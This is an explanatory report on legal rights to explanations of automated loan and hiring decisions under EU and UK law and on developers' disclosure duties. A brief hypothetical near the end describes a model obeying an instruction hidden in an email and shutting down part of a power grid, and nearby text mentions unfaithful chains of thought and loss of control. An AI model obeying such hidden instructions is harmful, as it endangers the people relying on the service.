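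At paragraph 61, the Court adds that people must be able to understand which of their personal data the controller used, and that complexity does not relieve the controller of its duty. A bank therefore can't refuse Lena an explanation because its ensemble is too complicated. The judgment also contains no exception for a bank that uses a language model and cannot find out how the model reached her rating. That bank would have to find an explanation that meets the standard or stop using the model for solely automated decisions.

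In paragraph 62, the Court suggests that the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell CK how far different personal data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation, which a company can work out without understanding how its model works internally. Radtke considers it an adequate answer to the black-box problem, though he notes that the Court was responding to the particular facts of CK's case. The Court's wording is also cautious, leaving the assessment to the national judges.

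A true counterfactual can still leave out important facts. Suppose the tree that removes 20 points for a settled default combined with a recent move leaves Lena with an ensemble score of 690, ten points short, and neither fact counts anywhere else. The bank can truthfully tell her that she would have got the loan if she had not moved, but she would also have got it without the default. If she hears only about the move, she has no reason to check whether the phone company reported the default correctly. The court did not specify how many such statements a controller must give, or which ones.

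The words "actually applied" matter most for developers because they amount to a legal requirement that explanations be faithful. A plausible reason that played no part in the model's calculation does not describe what the controller applied. The Vienna court had also asked whether CK must be able to verify the explanation herself. The CJEU did not go that far, but it said that she could obtain the credit profile used against her under her general right of access, and that the company must explain why that profile differed from the score it had sent her. Someone who suspects a false explanation but has found no such contradiction would usually need to go to a supervisory authority, which can demand the information it needs from the controller.

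### Trade secrets

Dun & Bradstreet Austria had argued from the start that its method was secret. Under Austrian law, people generally had no right of access if an answer would reveal a business secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR precludes such a rule, because the competing interests must be balanced case by case and a member state cannot fix the result in advance.

A controller that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, or personal data about other people, must now give the disputed material to the supervisory authority or court. The authority or court weighs the interests and decides whether the controller must disclose all of the material, part of it or none. The GDPR requires the authority's staff to keep what they learn confidential. The company's interest in secrecy still counts, but it should not lead to a refusal of all information.

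A bank that bought its scoring system may not have the disputed material, so the purchase contract should also let the bank obtain it for an authority or a court.

### Special rules for credit and platform work

Directive (EU) 2023/2225 on consumer credit covers most consumer loans of up to €100,000. Article 18 applies whenever a credit check involves automated processing of personal data, even if an employee takes the final decision. The consumer can demand a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. The consumer can also state a view and ask the lender to review the assessment and the refusal. A lender that rejects an application after such a check must tell the consumer about the automated processing and the right to a human assessment. Member states had to apply these rules from 20 November 2026. A directive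 binds states, so Lena would have to rely on the German law that implements it.

Directive (EU) 2024/2831 gives similar rights to people who find work through digital platforms, such as couriers and drivers. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to implement it. Under Article 11, workers can ask for an explanation of any decision that an automated system made or supported. If the platform suspends or closes an account or refuses to pay, it must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. If a worker asks for a review, the platform must reply in writing, with reasons, within two weeks.

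### One refusal under three laws

Suppose the bank's software gives Lena a score of 640, and a loan officer then opens her file and refuses the loan. Whether the GDPR's right to an explanation applies depends on what the officer does in practice. If officers at this bank spend half a minute on each low score and overrule two in every 1,000, the score plays the determining role, and Lena would have a strong case that the decision was solely automated. If they overrule 150 in every 1,000, after reading payslips and telephoning applicants, the bank can credibly say that a person decided. Lena could still obtain a copy of her data, including the score, but probably not an explanation of it under Article 15(1)(h).

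The credit directive and Article 86 do not depend on this distinction.

| | GDPR | Consumer credit directive | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which refusals it covers | Those that software in effect decided alone | Those after a credit check involving automated processing of personal data | Those based on the output of a high-risk system in Annex III |
| Who must answer | The bank, or an agency whose score was decisive | The bank | The bank, if it is the deployer |
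| What Lena learns | The procedure and principles actually applied to her data | How the assessment worked and how it affected the decision | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| What she can do next | Contest the decision and ask for human intervention | State her view and ask for a review | Complain to a market surveillance authority |
| When it applies | Since May 2018 | Under national law, due from 20 November 2026 | Probably not before December 2027 |

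Under Article 86(3), the AI Act's right to an explanation applies only "to the extent" that other EU law does not already provide it. BEUC says in a footnote that Article 86 does not apply wherever the GDPR's right to an explanation does. Radtke instead compares the two rights item by item, which fits the words "to the extent" better. In his view, the GDPR already covers the main elements of a solely automated decision, but Article 86 can still add an explanation of the AI system's role.

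Article 86 therefore adds little for Lena's loan. If the software in effect decided, the GDPR entitles her to the reasons, and if the officer decided, the credit directive entitles her to an explanation of the assessment, including how the automated processing affected the result. But if a recruiter reads a ranked list of job applicants and rejects those near the bottom after some thought of her own, the GDPR's right may not apply, and neither of the two directives covers ordinary recruitment. Article 86 could then be the rejected applicants' main route to an explanation.

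### How much Article 86 adds

AlgoSoc's essay, published before *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, predicted that Article 86 would add limited value but identified two gaps in the GDPR that it could fill. These are decisions that people and software make together, for example on public benefits, and decisions based on data that do not identify anyone, such as anonymised location records. Radtke, writing after the judgment, finds even less room for the new right, because almost every AI decision about an individual uses personal data and so falls under the GDPR. That may well close the second gap, but the first remains because Article 22 applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Even after *SCHUFA*, many decisions with real human involvement will fall outside it. *Déjà vu?* (2025), which compares the two laws, likewise concludes that Article 86 provides complementary protection.

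BEUC focuses more on what an explanation under Article 86 must contain. It argues that the *Dun & Bradstreet* standard also applies here, because the GDPR and the AI Act both use the word "meaningful" and because the CJEU derived the content of the right from its purpose. It quotes the American legal scholar Margot Kaminski, who wrote in 2019 that other legal rights often determine what transparency must provide. For instance, someone with a right to correct errors needs to be able to see them. BEUC concludes that an explanation under Article 86 should let people recognise breaches of the AI Act itself, such as biased data or a lack of effective human oversight. *The Right to an Explanation in Practice* (Metikoš and Ausloos, 2025) also treats the GDPR case law as a guide to the open questions about Article 86.

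BEUC's argument is persuasive on faithfulness. A bank that names factors that played no part has hardly given a meaningful account of the decision's main elements. A duty to reveal biased training data is harder to derive from the text. Article 86 covers the decision and the system's role in it, and the bank may know nothing about the data the provider used. The CJEU also relied heavily on the GDPR's right to contest a decision, which has no equivalent in the AI Act.

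### Enforcing the rights

A person who gets no answer under Article 86 can complain to a market surveillance authority under Article 85. The authority must take the complaint into account in its work, but the Act sets no deadline for the deployer's explanation and gives the person no right to a decision on the complaint. Demková considers this a very weak remedy. BEUC wants deployers that refuse an explanation to give their reasons within a short, fixed period. It also proposes that people first ask for the explanation and then complain if it points to a breach. Consumer organisations can now also enforce the AI Act through collective actions.

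The GDPR is much stronger on paper. A controller normally has one month to answer. The person can complain to a data protection authority, go to court and claim compensation, and fines for violating people's rights can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In practice, the process can be slow. In October 2019, CK won a final ruling in her dispute over a €10 contract, but more than five years later the Austrian courts were still working out what the company had to tell her.

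### The proposal to change Article 22

In November 2025, the Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in the Digital Omnibus, a package separate from the AI Act amendments that took effect in July 2026. One change would clarify that a company, such as a bank, can rely on the exception for solely automated decisions that are necessary for a contract even if an employee could have made the decision.

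Member states wavered over the proposal to weaken Article 22. In March 2026, EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed in *The Digital Omnibus* a first compromise text that dropped it. A later draft, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026) of 21 May, again included a recital saying that the fact that a human could make a decision does not prevent a company from automating it. It added that a company with several equally effective automated methods should use the least intrusive.

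The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October. Talks can begin only once the European Parliament has its own position, and its members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*). In mid-November, *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) still described the changes as proposals. Article 22 therefore applies in its original form.

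The change would make it easier to automate loan decisions, but it would not remove the right to have them explained. If banks responded by taking loan officers out of the process, more refusals would fall under the GDPR's right to an explanation. Another part of the package could restrict explanations more, because people obtain them through access requests. The Council's May draft would let a company refuse a request, or charge for it, if it can show that the person had an abusive intention, such as provoking a refusal to claim compensation. According to a European Trade Union Institute study reported by Turki, the Commission's proposal would weaken the data protection rights of all workers in the EU. Uber drivers, among others, have used access requests to defend their rights at work.

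## What the UK's principles and data protection law ask

If Lena lived in Leeds and a British bank refused her the loan, she could not enforce the government's principle that AI systems should be explainable, but she could enforce data protection law. The UK took that law over from the EU and has since rewritten its rules on decisions made by software alone.

### How much explanation is "appropriate"

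"Appropriate transparency and explainability" is one of five principles in the UK government's 2023 white paper. The other four are safety, security and robustness; fairness; accountability and governance; and contestability and redress. The government defines explainability as how far relevant parties can "access, interpret and understand the decision-making processes of an AI system". A bank does not meet this definition just by disclosing that it uses a language model.

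The word "appropriate" makes the principle less demanding. At a minimum, regulators need enough information to apply the other four principles, for example to find out who is accountable, and people directly affected need enough to enforce their rights. Beyond that, how much explanation is appropriate depends on the risk and on "what is achievable given the state of the art". A points table can be explained as well as the risk requires, but if a language model refuses loans, the risk may require a better explanation than the state of the art can supply. The white paper does not settle which consideration should prevail in that case. A regulator could accept a weak explanation because no better one exists, or could conclude that a bank should not use such a model for loans.

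Some passages favour the stricter answer. The government lists credit scores among outcomes that significantly affect people's lives, and says high-impact decisions should be justifiable and not arbitrary. It also warns that companies may unknowingly break the law if the systems they use aren't explainable enough. In an annex, it suggests that regulators consider requiring companies to justify a decision to the person concerned if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. It also expects regulators to set explainability requirements, particularly for riskier systems, but to weigh them against "technical tradeoffs with system robustness".

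Some regulators had already begun work on explainability. In Project Glass Box, for example, the medicines regulator (the MHRA) was studying how far people's ability to interpret an AI medical device affects its safety and effectiveness.

### Principles without a statute

The principles are not in statute, so regulators can act on them only through their existing powers. Some regulators told the government that they lacked a statutory basis for applying the principles. The government expected to introduce a duty on regulators to have "due regard" to the principles, but said it might drop the idea if the voluntary approach worked. Parliament has not enacted the duty. In February 2024 the government issued initial voluntary guidance to regulators and asked the main ones to publish their plans for AI by the end of April. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI,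 MPs told* reports that at least 13 regulators have responsibilities for AI but none is dedicated to it.

Two parliamentary committees have since called this arrangement inadequate. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, published by the Joint Committee on Human Rights in September 2026, described the law as "patchy and confused". The committee was concerned that people often do not know that AI affects them, that nobody can tell why opaque systems produce their results, and that developers can pass liability to the less powerful companies that deploy their systems. *Guardrails for growth*, published by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee in November 2026, listed ten gaps, including the lack of statutory powers to access models.

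Ministers have not produced the AI bill they had long promised. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham told MPs that common international principles should come before further national legislation. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that he hopes the G20 countries will reach an agreement in November 2027 and that the government has set no timetable for a bill. The proposed agreement covers developer transparency and human oversight, but it mainly concerns advanced systems that help to build their successors. Ministers have also proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that, according to Smith's *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026), would give the government broad discretion to inspect AI companies and test their products. Neither plan would give someone refused a loan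 the right to be told why.

### From prohibition to permission

The binding rules are in the UK GDPR, the British version of the EU's data protection law. Its Article 22 used to be much like the EU's, which forbids software from making significant decisions alone unless one of three exceptions applies. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, Erskine-Fox describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". The new articles took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not cover earlier decisions.

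A British bank that lets software refuse loans can now rely on almost any legal ground for using personal data, including its own legitimate interests. Article 22B rules out one ground, which Parliament created in 2025 for purposes such as preventing crime and responding to emergencies. It also keeps limits on decisions based "entirely or partly" on special categories of data, such as health, religion, ethnicity or trade union membership. For these, the bank needs explicit consent, or a contractual or legal reason combined with a substantial public interest.

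This exception could matter a lot for opaque models. A year of bank statements may show payments to a clinic, a church and a union. If the bank uses a points table with no criterion for such payments, it can easily show that they did not affect its decision. If it gives the full statements to a language model, it may be unable to show this, so it may not know whether the stricter rule applies. Removing the payments before giving the statements to the model would be safer than arguing afterwards about how they affected its output.

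### When a person is meaningfully involved

The safeguards apply only to decisions based solely on automated processing. Under Article 22A of the UK GDPR, a decision meets this test if "there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision was reached through profiling, which includes credit scoring.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, published draft guidance on the new articles on 31 March 2026. The law firm Arnold & Porter, in *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code* (2026), summarises the guidance's test of human involvement as active review before a decision takes effect, rather than a token sign-off. An officer who spends half a minute on each low score would probably fail this test. If the officer instead read payslips and telephoned applicants, the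 review would probably pass, and the bank would not have to give Lena any of the safeguards.

Companies may misjudge whether a person is meaningfully involved in their decisions, as the ICO found with employers that use automated recruitment tools. Opaque scores make the problem worse. If the officer cannot tell why Lena's rating is low, she has little to assess except the rating, and a bank that relies on her signature may struggle to show that she did more than approve it. Article 22D also lets ministers specify by regulations, with the approval of both Houses of Parliament, what does or does not count as meaningful involvement.

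### Four safeguards

Under Article 22C(2), an organisation that takes a significant decision solely by automated means must have measures that:

- provide the person with information about the decision;
- enable the person to make representations about it;
- enable the person to obtain human intervention;
- enable the person to contest it.

The article does not mention an explanation or reasons. A bank could argue that it has provided "information about decisions" by telling Lena that software assessed her application and refused it. Article 22D also allows ministers to rule this out by adding safeguards or specifying which measures are insufficient. For now, the main argument against a notice with so little detail comes from the ICO.

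In *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), part of the draft guidance, the ICO interprets the first safeguard as a duty to explain the individual outcome. Repeating the privacy notice's general description of how the system reaches decisions is not enough. The ICO bases this on the safeguard's purpose, because people need to understand what in their own case influenced the decision before they can sensibly choose whether to challenge it. The EU's Court of Justice reasoned in much the same way about the GDPR.

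For an automated loan decision, the ICO suggests a person might need to know which data the lender processed, what period the data covered, what the system decided and which risk factors it identified. The lender should also name the factors that contributed to the outcome, and disclose any profiling and any data from another company that influenced the decision. It must tell the person how to challenge the decision, and should do so when it gives them the result.

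If the British bank used a points table like SCHUFA's, it could meet all of this in a short letter. In it, the bank would give Lena's score of 640 and the cut-off of 700, explain that the settled phone bill lowered her score by 129 points, name the agency that supplied the entry, and tell her whom to contact if the entry is wrong.

If Lena requests human intervention, the bank must have someone with the authority to change the decision review it. The reviewer should have the original data, anything Lena adds, and enough training to know the system's limits. Occasional spot checks do not count, because Lena must be able to start the review herself. The bank must act within one month, or three if the request is complex. The ICO also advises organisations to track the results, since a high rate of reversals may indicate a fault in the system.

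### Rules that nobody can state

The hardest ICO requirement for developers to meet is that an organisation "must understand the underlying rules" that apply to its automated decisions "or factors that have influenced" them, so that it can explain them. The ICO reads this understanding as a legal obligation, since it uses "must" for legal requirements and "should" for good practice. Rijo (2026), in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*, notes this distinction in another ICO document.

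The word "or" leaves some room for complex models. A bank using a points table can state the rules. A bank using an ensemble of 500 trees could print the rules, but nobody could use them, so it would have to identify the factors instead. A bank using a language model cannot state the rules, but it can still test for factors, for example by deleting the late payment to the phone company from Lena's statements and running the model again. It would need to repeat the test because the same statements can produce different ratings. If the rating averaged 640 over 50 runs with the payment and 710 over 50 runs without it, the bank would have good evidence that the payment influenced the rating.

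It is uncertain whether this amounts to understanding. The ICO's wording supports the view that it does, since a factor can influence a result even if nobody knows the mechanism. But the draft refers to factors that "have influenced" the decision, so neither a list of plausible risks the bank never tested nor the model's own written account of its reasons would be enough. A single test may also miss factors that matter only in combination. The draft has no exemption for models that are too complex to explain.

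Its advice on records fits complex models less well because it assumes a system that works through identifiable steps. Organisations should use a system with an audit trail of "the key decision points" or the factors considered at them, and should understand why the system did not prefer any alternatives it considered. A bank can log the statements, the instructions to the language model, the rating and the cut-off, but the log will contain no decision points from inside the model. Since this part of the guidance uses "should", a bank could depart from it if it met the legal duty another way, but relying only on a log of inputs and outputs would be risky.

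### Draft guidance and a code still to come

None of this guidance is final. The consultation closed on 29 May 2026, and in August Arnold & Porter expected the final version that summer. An undated ICO page, *Technology*, gives the publication date as winter 2026. *AdTech 3.0* (2026), an ICO report on online advertising dated 13 November, still describes the ICO's guidance on AI and automated decisions as "forthcoming". By then the Information Commission had replaced the Information Commissioner's Office, but it still uses the initials ICO.

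Regulations in force since 12 May 2026 (SI 2026/425) require the ICO to prepare a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decision-making that includes children's data. They impose no new duties on businesses. Once the code is in force, which Arnold & Porter expects in 2027, courts must take it into account in relevant cases and the ICO must do so in its enforcement. The draft guidance will inform the code, and so will evidence that the ICO collected until 20 November on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Stan (2026), in *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*, quotes the regulator's Richard Nevinson as saying that "autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance", so the ICO is unlikely to make an exception for agents.

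The duties already apply, even though the code is missing. A breach of Article 22C can bring a fine of up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

### Six types of explanation

Organisations that want more practical help can use *Explaining decisions made with AI*, which the ICO and the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, first published in 2020. It is not a statutory code, but the ICO still lists it among the guidance on which its current work builds. It distinguishes six types of explanation, which would answer different questions that Lena might ask:

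- rationale: why did the system reach this result?
- responsibility: who developed and runs the system, and whom can she ask for a review?
- data: which data about her did the bank use, and what data did the developer train the model on?
- fairness: what has the bank done to check that the system does not treat some groups unjustifiably worse?
- safety and performance: how accurate and reliable is the system?
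- impact: what effects could the system and its decisions have on her and on others?

Only the rationale depends directly on how the model turned Lena's data into a score. A bank with an opaque model could answer the other five questions well from its contracts, records and tests. Those answers would help Lena and might reveal a wrong entry in her file, but they would not meet the ICO's draft standard, which requires the reasons for the individual outcome. The 2020 guidance advises organisations to use black-box models only after weighing the risks, and only with tools that can supply a suitable explanation.

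### Public bodies and their algorithm records

Public bodies also have the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a template for describing the algorithmic tools they use. The government publishes the completed records online. Each record has a short summary for the general public and a longer part on who owns the tool, why the body uses it, what data it relies on, how staff oversee it and what risks it carries. The standard covers tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that interact with people directly.

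The government made the standard mandatory for central departments in February 2024 and later extended the requirement to some agencies that deliver public services. The requirement is government policy, not a statutory duty. Departments were slow to comply. The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee found in *Use of AI in Government* (2025) that only 33 records had appeared by January 2025.

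A record can tell a benefit claimant that a department uses software to select claims for checks. She would still need data protection law to find out why the software selected hers, but without the record she might not know about the software and so would be unlikely to ask.

### How well financial firms understand their AI

Financial regulators have relied mainly on general rules. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how firms treat customers, acknowledged in its *AI Update* (2024) that its rules do not specifically address the explainability of AI. It pointed instead to general duties such as the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to communicate in a way that customers can understand. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks' financial soundness, expects large banks to control the risks of their models. Its policy, which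 took effect in May 2024, lists poor interpretability and explainability among the factors that can make a model riskier, so a bank could have to control an opaque model more closely even if no customer asks about it.

The Bank of England and the FCA have also asked firms how well they understand the AI they use. *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports answers from 118 firms, three-quarters of which already used AI. In the survey, 46% said they only partially understood the technologies they used, while 34% said they understood them completely. The regulators link this partial understanding largely to models from other companies, which accounted for a third of all AI uses, up from 17% in 2022.

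The survey suggests that firms understand bought systems least, yet under the ICO's draft a bank that buys its scoring system is responsible for explaining the decisions. However, firms rated themselves, respondents may have interpreted "understanding" differently, and a bank might understand its credit-scoring model thoroughly but know little about the chatbot on its website. The survey therefore does not show that half of all British lenders cannot explain a refusal. Firms also described only 2% of their uses as fully autonomous, so if they are right, few uses would fall under Article 22C.

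### The same refusal in Leeds and Leipzig

Suppose Lena applies for a loan online, software scores her at 640, and the bank's website shows a refusal before any employee has seen the application. The table shows her legal position in the EU and the UK.

| | Leeds | Leipzig |
|---|---|---|
| May software decide alone? | Yes, on almost any legal ground, with strict limits for special categories of data | Only if necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent |
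| What must the bank tell her unasked? | Information about the decision and how to challenge it; in the ICO's draft view, also the reasons | That it processed her data automatically and that she can ask for a human assessment |
| What must an explanation contain? | The rules, or the factors that influenced the decision (ICO draft) | The procedure and principles actually applied to her data (Court of Justice) |
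| What if an officer really decides? | Article 22C no longer applies | The rules on consumer credit still entitle her to an explanation |
| What must the developer do? | Nothing specific to AI | Meet the AI Act's requirements, from December 2027 |

The difference in the first row may matter less to Lena than it appears. Banks in the EU can often argue that an automated decision is necessary for a contract, and in both places she can ask for a person to review the refusal. If the ICO keeps its reading in the final guidance, she would have an advantage in Leeds, because the bank would have to give her reasons without her asking.

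In Leipzig, however, Lena's right to an explanation is firmer. The judgments on Dun & Bradstreet Austria and SCHUFA date from after Brexit, so British courts may consider them but do not have to follow them. The difference matters most if the score came from a credit agency. In the EU, the agency may have to explain the score if the lender draws strongly on it. In the UK, Article 22C puts the duty on the organisation that takes the decision or has it taken on its behalf, and a court might find that only the bank has this duty. Her explanation would then depend on what the bank had obtained from the agency.

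EU and UK rights differ most when a loan officer is meaningfully involved in the decision. Lena could still demand an explanation of the credit assessment in Leipzig, and Article 86 of the AI Act may later give rejected job applicants a similar right. In Leeds, she could get a copy of her data and complain about how the bank treated her, but data protection law would give her no specific right to the reasons. A British bank could therefore reduce its obligations to her by adding a conscientious loan officer, even if the officer relies partly on a score that neither the officer nor the bank can explain.

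The law also gives the bank in Leeds less help in getting information from the developer. No British rule corresponds to Article 13 of the AI Act, so the bank has to negotiate for documentation, access for testing and explanations of individual scores. A British developer that sells the same system in Germany will have to meet the EU requirements, and its British customers could ask for the same material.

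## What developers of general-purpose models must disclose

A bank or employer that wants to use a large language model usually pays a company such as OpenAI or Google for access rather than training its own. What it can tell its customers and regulators therefore depends partly on what that company discloses. The AI Act calls these models "general-purpose" because they can do many different tasks and other companies can build them into many systems. The Act's rules for their developers have applied since August 2025. Developers must disclose a good deal about how they designed, trained and tested a model, but no rule requires them to explain why it behaves as it does.

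### Documents for authorities, builders and the public

Article 53 of the amended EU AI Act, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 53*, requires the developer of a general-purpose model to write technical documentation, give information about the model to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

The technical documentation must cover the training and testing process and "the results of its evaluation". *Annex XI*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, also requires the main design choices and the reasons for them, what the model "is designed to optimise for", the training data, and the computing power and energy used. The developer gives the documentation to national authorities and the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, only on request. Like the documentation for high-risk systems,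 it describes how a model was made but does not explain individual outputs, such as why the model rates one CV above another.

The EU AI Act requires the developer of a model to give companies building on it enough information to have "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model and to comply with their own duties. The minimum list in Annex XII includes the model's intended tasks, acceptable use policy, architecture, number of parameters, and the type and origin of its training data, but not its limitations or test results. Developers can also invoke trade secrets to withhold information.

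A builder could still argue that the maker must provide more information, because Annex XII is only a minimum and Article 53 requires information that enables builders to comply with the Act. Article 13 requires the provider of a high-risk system to enable deployers to interpret its output, so the maker arguably has to supply what the provider needs to do that. This argument is strong for facts the maker already has, such as a measured error rate. It is weaker for the reasons behind individual outputs, because Article 53 refers only to capabilities and limitations, and the maker often doesn't know those reasons either.

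The public summary of training content must be "sufficiently detailed" and follow an AI Office template, which uses categories such as web crawling, user data and synthetic data. The summary may help an author who suspects that a developer used her books, but a rejected job applicant could not use it to trace her rating to anything in the training data.

Makers that release a model and its parameters under a free and open-source licence need only have the copyright policy and publish the summary, unless the model poses systemic risk. Builders can examine such a model themselves, but may not have the maker's documentation.

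### The Model Documentation Form

Developers can use a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed all of it, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it must show in other ways that it meets the transparency and copyright rules.

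The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Transparency Chapter* (Oliver and Bommasani, 2025) sets out three measures. Developers can meet the first by completing the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*, which specifies who may see each answer. The table shows the fields most relevant to a model's behaviour.

| Field | Recommended length | Authorities, on request | Companies building on the model |
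|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 20 words | Yes | Yes |
| Design of the model, with reasons and assumptions | 100 words | Yes | No |
| Training process and what the model optimises for | 400 words | Yes | No |
| How and why the maker made key training choices | 200 words | Yes | No |
| Intended or prohibited uses | 200 words | Yes | Yes |
| Systems the model is or is not suitable for | Up to 300 words | Yes | Yes |
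| Cleaning and processing of the training data | 300 words | Yes | Yes |
| Measures against identifiable bias in the data | 200 words | Yes | No |

The first four fields, on design and training, add up to 720 words. The form's sample answer about training describes a model that starts with random weights, learns to predict the next word, and then goes through data on human preferences ten times. A developer could write such an answer without understanding any particular behaviour of its model.

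The form has no field for test results or known limitations, although Article 53 mentions both. Another measure in the Code partly fills this gap by requiring signatories to answer, normally within 14 days, builders' requests for further information they need to understand the model's capabilities and limitations. Confidentiality still applies, and the builder has to know what to ask. Completing the form does not prove that a maker has complied with the law, because the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

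### Extra duties for the most advanced models

The Act imposes further duties on developers of models with systemic risk, meaning risk that comes from the most advanced capabilities and could greatly affect the EU as a whole. It presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The experts who led the Code's drafting said in a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu that they expected only about 5 to 15 companies to have these duties.

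Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) summarises the extra duties for models with systemic risk. Developers must evaluate these models, including by trying to provoke harmful behaviour. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattacks. Annex XI also requires them to document their test results and their method for identifying limitations. The AI Office therefore learns much more about the behaviour of these models than about that of smaller ones.

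The Code's safety chapter never uses the word "interpretability", but it does address reasoning text and the inside of models. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Safety and Security Chapter*, include "lack of appropriate model explainability or transparency" among the possible sources of systemic risk. They also refer several times to the chain of thought, the reasoning text that a language model writes before its answer:

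- Makers must generally give independent evaluators access to chains of thought, if available, after a model's release.
- Possible safety measures include removing training data that could make chains of thought unfaithful.
- When reporting on a model to the AI Office, a maker might need to disclose that its chain of thought has become harder for people to read.

Teams that evaluate a model should also have access, where appropriate, to its activations (the numbers computed inside the network as it runs), which could help them investigate the causes of its behaviour. The developer does not have to find those causes before releasing the model, but it must justify in detail why the systemic risks are acceptable, and it can use test results and safeguards to do so. The Code also does not require a model to produce a chain of thought. A later section covers whether such text gives the model's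 real reasons.

Developers come closest to having a duty to explain a model's behaviour after a serious incident, when they must send the AI Office a root cause analysis. It must describe the outputs that led to the incident and what contributed to them, including the inputs and any failed safeguards. The Code requires developers to provide this information only "to the best of their knowledge". If a model that handles email for a power company obeyed an instruction hidden in a message and shut down part of the grid, the developer could report the hidden instruction and the filter that missed it without being able to explain why the model obeyed.

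Under the chapter, developers must always examine four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over AI, large cyberattacks and large-scale manipulation. These are different harms from an unfair refusal. Developers must also consider discrimination when they look for other systemic risks, but the Code does not require them to explain decisions about individuals.

### Why Article 50 is not a right to an explanation

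The "transparency obligations" in Article 50, which have applied since 2 August 2026, are mainly duties to disclose the use of AI rather than to explain it. Providers must ensure that people know when they are dealing directly with an AI system, unless this is obvious, and must put machine-readable marks on generated images, audio, video and text. Deployers must label deepfakes and unreviewed AI-generated text on matters of public interest.

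The European Commission published its *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* on 20 July 2026. A separate voluntary code covers marking and labelling.

These duties require companies to explain very little. If Lena asks her bank's chatbot about a loan, Article 50 entitles her to know that she is talking to a machine, but not why it gave its answer. Companies must tell people when they use emotion recognition on them, but the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that they need not say what it is for. The chatbot rule doesn't cover systems that have no direct contact with people, so Article 50 doesn't require an employer to tell applicants that software ranked their CVs.

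### A recruiter builds on a rented model

Suppose a 40-person recruitment agency in Hamburg wants software to rank job applicants. It pays for access to a language model through an API, which lets its software send text to the developer's servers and receive text back. The agency instructs the model to rate each CV from 0 to 100 against the job advertisement, and its recruiters invite the highest-rated applicants to interview.

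The agency is the provider of a high-risk system because it developed a recruitment tool and put it into service under its own name. It is also the deployer because its staff use the tool. The company that made the model remains responsible for the model but does not become the provider of the tool. Training the model further on old applications would rarely make the agency the model's provider. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, companies that modify a general-purpose model become its provider only in exceptional cases.

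If the agency launches the tool after 2 December 2027, it will need technical documentation, accuracy figures and instructions that let its recruiters interpret the ratings. The model's maker should automatically give the agency the acceptable use policy, which may forbid using the model for recruitment, and general information about the training data. The agency can also request information about known limitations, such as poor results with CVs in certain languages.

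The agency can also use the written agreement that the Act requires between it and the maker. Article 25(4) bases what the maker must provide on the "generally acknowledged state of the art". The EU's amended wording applies the requirement even to general-purpose models released under open-source licences. But an agency of this size will probably have to accept the maker's standard terms, and the state of the art may not include a reliable way to explain a rating.

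The maker probably has no figures on how well its model ranks applicants for nursing jobs in Hamburg, so the agency has to measure that itself. It can also test what influences the ratings. For example, it could take 500 old CVs and add a 14-month gap for parental leave to a copy of each. If the average rating falls from 71 to 64, the agency knows that the gap lowers a rating by about seven points on average. It could then test copies with a sabbatical or an unexplained gap to find out whether the gap itself or the reason for it affects the rating.

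However, the agency cannot use the API to find out how the model learned this pattern or what happens inside the network when the model processes text about parental leave. The agency may not see the whole chain of thought either, since some makers hide it. Annex XII also gives the agency no right to the maker's reasons for its training choices or its description of measures against bias. A national authority investigating the agency could ask the AI Office to obtain both from the maker. The authority might then know more than the agency about what caused a fault for which the agency is responsible.

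Better contracts would help with information the maker withholds, but not if the maker doesn't know why parental leave lowers the rating. In that case, even if both companies cooperated fully, a rejected applicant would get at best what the agency had found by testing.

### What the Commission can enforce

Developers' duties under Article 53 applied for a year before the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) lists requests for information, access to models and recalls among these powers. Under Article 92, the Commission can also test a model through an API or with deeper access that includes source code. For large companies, the maximum fine is the same as for breaches of the high-risk duties. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

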